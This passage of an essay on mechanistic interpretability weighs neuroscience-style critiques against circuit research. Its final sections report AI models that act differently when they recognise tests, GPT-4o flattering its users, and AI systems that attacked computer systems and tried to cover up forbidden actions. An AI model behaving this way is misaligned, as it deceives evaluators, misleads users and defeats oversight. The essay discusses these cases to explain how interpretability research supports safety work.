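These results support using population activity, but not holism. Zou and colleagues look for a direction that represents honesty and that they can turn up or down. If this works as intended, honesty is a separable part of the model, even though it is spread over many units. Many circuit researchers also define features as directions, so they are already partly Hopfieldian. The two programmes disagree about whether one must also trace how features affect each other. Zou and colleagues think representations deserve study at their own level, as biology does alongside chemistry, but they want both kinds of research.

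### Spread out but separable

A feature can be spread over several units and still be separated from other features, as a network with two units shows. Let feature a lie along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature b along (1, −1)/√2. These directions are at right angles, and each uses both units equally. If a = 3 and b = 1, the units' activations are 4/√2 and 2/√2, or about 2.83 and 1.41. Weighting these activations by each direction's components and adding them gives back a = 3 and b = 1.

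Ablating the second unit sets its activation to zero, which lowers a to 2 and raises b to 2. Removing direction a instead, by subtracting 3 × (1, 1)/√2 from the activations, lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The features are therefore separable, but a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that they are hopelessly entangled, having ablated a unit rather than a feature's direction. In a transformer's residual stream, where no single dimension is special, a researcher who ablates one dimension is likely to make the same mistake.

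Superposition makes features harder to read because their directions can't all be at right angles. For example, three features can share two units along directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer. If two are active at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each and the third is −1. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

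Intervening on one feature now affects the others. If only the second feature is active, removing the first feature's direction cuts the second's reading from 1 to 0.75. But two units are an extreme case. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. How separable the features are therefore depends on how many the model uses together.

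Holism therefore requires that no choice of directions yields parts one can change with limited and predictable effects, which is a stronger claim than that features are spread over units. Mixed selectivity suggests how this could happen, because later units may respond to combinations that no list of single features includes. One can add a new feature for each combination, such as xy in the earlier example. But ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and if a model treated each one differently, a complete list of features would be too long to explain much. Population codes alone don't show that transformers work this way.

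### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against circuits

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, relies less on neurons. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. The essay argues that AI models are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components, and that such systems have properties their components lack. It notes that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron, and that people often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

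These examples are good reasons to study larger parts, but not to stop studying parts altogether. Weather forecasters use pressure, temperature and fronts, which are parts of a description even though none of them is a property of a single molecule. A driver's failure to explain a parking decision shows the limits of introspection, but interpretability researchers don't have to rely on introspection because they can record and change a model's activations.

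Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression, as Lillicrap and Kording did. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were enough, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. They add that a summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a whole model from a short list of circuits, and it is at least as serious for representation engineering. A single honesty direction simplifies the model even more than a circuit does, and it does not cover the unusual prompts on which the model is dishonest in some other way.

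Another argument for understanding transformers as wholes is that models often keep much the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the organisation among components matters more than the components themselves. Zou and colleagues go further and call such findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

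The fact that a transformer still works after losing a layer does not show that it must be understood as a whole. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one takes away its contribution and leaves the others in place. The model may also have spare circuits, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The microprocessor, for comparison, is modular throughout, yet it still started every game after many of the lesions. A model can also lose a specific ability that nobody tested while its overall behaviour survives.

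Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record also supports them, and they describe its practical returns as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of a model's layers, but saliency maps don't describe circuits. In another example, from 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. One would expect single-unit labels to fail in this way if features are directions across many units.

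The essay's evidence from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, is more relevant. After months of work, researchers identified a circuit, a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so the circuit explained only part of the ability and other parts of the model must also have been involved.

Sparse autoencoders should offer a more direct test of separability, since researchers use them to split activations into features. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority after disappointing results. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or that the model may not work with a neat set of human concepts.

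The model could have separable parts under either explanation. The two-unit example shows that a feature can be spread over every unit and still be separable, and a part may be separable without matching any human concept. The DeepMind result is evidence against sparse autoencoders as a way of finding features, but only weak evidence that there were no features to find, because a simpler method did better at the same task.

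A better test of separability is to change one feature and see what else changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas question, using features from a model related to the sparse autoencoder. Their experiment is good evidence that one step of one computation was separable, but a holist can accept that and still doubt that most of what the model does is separable.

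## Does better access to the network answer the warning from neuroscience?

The Dallas experiment depended on access that neuroscientists don't have. The researchers could record every unit, read every weight and change one feature while keeping the prompt the same. Some defenders of mechanistic interpretability think this access is a good reason to expect more progress on transformers than on brains.

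### Olah's list

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah argues that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited choice over which ones, and can present a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every unit in a network on millions of images, without noise, and return to the same units later. He also has the weight of every connection, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show a neuroscientist which ones excite, which inhibit, or how strongly.

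Image networks also reuse the same weights to make copies of a unit for different positions in the picture, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah says this reuse often cuts the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

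To find out what a unit detects, researchers can start with random noise and adjust the image until the unit responds strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the unit fire more, though Olah qualifies this because researchers also impose constraints to keep such images readable. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit detects more than ears. Neuroscientists have tried the same method using an artificial network as a model of the brain, but the image may then contain things that excite the model and not the brain.

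Researchers can also silence any unit, force it on, or edit single weights, all without harming animals. Olah cites an experiment in which silencing units removed trees from generated images, and another in which it left a game-playing agent unable to see one enemy but kept its other skills intact. The last advantage he lists is that everyone can study the same network. He and his collaborators all know which unit of InceptionV1 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

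Olah still considered neuroscience relevant despite these advantages. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note written later that year, he said he had once thought the connection was superficial. He changed his mind because he kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains, such as units that resemble the concept cells found in epilepsy patients.

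In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues more broadly that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that the difficulty of understanding living things has not deterred biologists. He accepts that current methods may turn out to be the wrong ones.

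### The chip had most of these advantages

Neither Olah nor Potts mentions the microprocessor study, though it directly tests their argument. Jonas and Kording had a full wiring diagram, a noiseless record of every transistor and exact lesions. The chip was closed and deterministic, and anyone could simulate it. People had also designed it more completely than they design a transformer, whose weights come from training. It had only 3,510 transistors, so studying it hardly required the savings from repeated parts. Neuroscience's methods still didn't explain how the chip processes information, so access alone is not enough.

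Some items on Olah's list also help less with a transformer than with an image network. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, but it still has many distinct units. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP units, with 49,152 in each of its 96 layers. Optimised inputs are also harder to make, because researchers can't adjust tokens gradually as they can pixels.

Weights can mislead researchers even when all of them are known. In a transformer, one feature influences a later one by writing to the residual stream in a direction that the later one reads. The more the two directions overlap, the larger the weight between the features. Since the stream has fewer dimensions than the model has features, unrelated features overlap by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that a large weight can therefore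 join two features that never interact on real text. Researchers had already found that many of these weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together.

If Nick Cammarata is right, he and Olah made a basic mistake even with the shared network that Olah praises. In 2019, they found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over units for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says they were wrong to assume that later units recovered the car feature from that combination. He says nothing in the network does this, which anyone could have checked using the weights. He knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

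Cammarata's broader working hypothesis is that single units are mostly understandable without any untangling. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the unit responses had one main job and only 2–4% remained unexplained. An automated project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. If the new figures hold up, they favour the view that transformers have separable parts. But the same sort of evidence, a unit's apparent job, misled researchers studying the chip, where transistors seemed tuned to brightness, so the figures need support from interventions.

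### Replacing Texas with California

Jonas and Kording made little use of their control over the chip's input, and they had no specific hypothesis about what each transistor did. With a transformer, researchers can choose a prompt that isolates one small task, propose the steps by which the model completes it, and predict what will happen if they change one of those steps.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model works out the state before the capital in the Dallas prompt. If it does, replacing "Texas" partway through the computation should change the answer. When they substituted "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though places that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

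This swap is much more informative than a lesion on the chip. A lesion could only stop a game or leave it running, and many kinds of damage stop a game. The model could have responded to the swap with any word in its vocabulary, and the hypothesis predicted the right one. A comparable experiment on the chip would be to replace the number in one register halfway through an addition and predict the new sum.

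The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and even then, Anthropic said in 2025, understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. Researchers also have no engineer's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the results against. The swap confirms one prediction of the two-step account, but it can't show what the account leaves out.

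### Too many experiments, and misleading ones

*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives two reasons why even exact interventions may not be enough. It also says that people have known for nearly a decade that neuroscience tools can fail on modestly complex circuitry. This probably refers to Jonas and Kording, though the essay does not name them.

Even with better access, understanding a network can require too many experiments. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand its circuits completely grows exponentially with the number of units, and accepting an approximate understanding does not remove the problem. The chip in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" has 3,510 transistors to silence one at a time, but about 6.2 million pairs and 2³⁵¹⁰ possible sets, a number with more than a thousand digits.

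Researchers can't safely rely on silencing one unit at a time, because networks often have backups. If either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, silencing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests each separately but never silences both together will conclude that neither matters. The Dallas prompt may be an example, since the model had a memorised shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route.

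A worst-case result doesn't show that real transformers require this many experiments. A network whose parts rarely interact would need far fewer. Checking an explanation also takes fewer experiments than finding one. In tests by Méloux and colleagues on the 6502 and other simulated systems, about 30 interventions were usually enough to detect a false explanation. The exponential number of experiments is a serious obstacle to searching without a hypothesis, which is another reason to start with one.

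The essay's other reason is what it calls localisation illusions, in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. This can happen when the intervention activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one unit's activation is 1 when a prompt mentions France and −1 when it mentions Germany, but no later part of the model uses it. A second unit can make the model answer "Paris", but its activation is 0 on all ordinary prompts. The two units' activations are (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Germany.

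A researcher suspects that the country lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and patches that direction from the France prompt into the Germany prompt. The readings along it are 1/√2 for France and −1/√2 for Germany, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the activations become (0, 1). The second unit is now on, and the model answers "Paris" as predicted, but it does not use that direction when it answers normally. This objection applies less to the Sacramento result, because the "California" features were active on the Oakland prompt, where the model named Sacramento without any intervention.

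A different illusion arises when researchers summarise a network's activity in a few dimensions. The summary may describe the model's behaviour well on the original data but fail on new kinds of input.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Besides missing real structure, as in the chip study, methods can find structure that doesn't exist, and researchers need to know how often this happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging experiment on this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content. That analysis ran a very large number of separate tests without correcting for how many there were. If a researcher tests 1,000 places where nothing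 is happening and accepts a 5% chance of error in each, about 50 will look significant.

The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an early transformer, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and looks for activity that tracks whether each review is positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some correlations look significant, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing.

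A correction removes the correlations, but the probe is a harder problem. Even a random network usually turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. The vectors do contain this information, but it was already in the words, and the network did nothing to extract it.

*Dead Salmons* cites other researchers who have seen the same failure with more sophisticated tools. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Exhaustive searches of toy networks find many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm by intervening on both can also find a match in random networks, so causal evidence doesn't guarantee that a method avoids this failure.

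These results mean that a researcher can't infer learned structure from readable features alone. The features in trained models may still be real, since a method can find something in a random network and still find more in a trained one. *Dead Salmons* therefore proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting only what exceeds that baseline. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also scramble one block of a network, or use a copy from partway through training, to locate the source of an effect.

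Researchers can create an untrained copy of a network, with the same architecture, by running one command, whereas nobody can grow a copy of a patient's brain that has the same anatomy but has never learned anything. Olah's list omits this advantage of access.

Researchers can also build small networks for a known purpose, which gives them the ground truth that large models lack. In work that preceded the study by Turner and colleagues, Anthropic researchers trained a toy model to implement a known circuit and found that a weight's effect on the model's error predicted whether the weight belonged to that circuit. This is encouraging because the measure separates real connections from accidental ones. But the toy model had a single narrow channel, and a method that works there may fail on a transformer with many layers.

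### Would more neuroscience help?

In a 2024 paper applying Marr's levels to artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should borrow more from neuroscience. They think both fields face the same challenge of explaining how the joint activity of many units produces complex behaviour, and they recommend different tools for each of Marr's levels. An earlier review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, also described analysing these networks as a shared problem, but noted that biological networks are substantially more complex.

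Jonas and Kording's chip study gives this advice some support, since they thought that with better theory, researchers would have known what to look for. But more tools also give researchers more ways to find something in a random network. Neuroscientists' experience with false results may be more useful to interpretability than any particular technique. After the dead salmon study, they discovered that common statistical procedures produced too many false positives, and that research groups given the same data and the same question reached different answers.

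Lindsay, Petrucco, and Méloux and colleagues all cite the chip study, for different purposes, but none of their arguments requires giving up on circuits.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from the goal of fully explaining a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up "ambitious" reverse engineering to work on problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding.

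Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with few active features, and later realised that they didn't know what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tasks, such as testing their prediction that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which it mostly did not. They don't claim that the more ambitious programme is impossible.

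The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They changed a pattern of activity without first tracing a circuit, much as Zou and colleagues recommend. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to measurable tasks. The DeepMind team bases its reasons for the change on what has worked on language models, not on the comparison with brains.

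Potts, though a defender of the field, had said something similar four months earlier. He could not point to a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt.

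Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It had earlier aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, because it increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The company also needs to find out what caused incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. None of these practical reasons depends on how brains work.

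Neuroscience may still be a source of ideas about what to look for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* describes an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. "Global workspace" is also the name of a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many processes at once. Researchers can test for such a workspace in a transformer whether or not the theory is right about brains.
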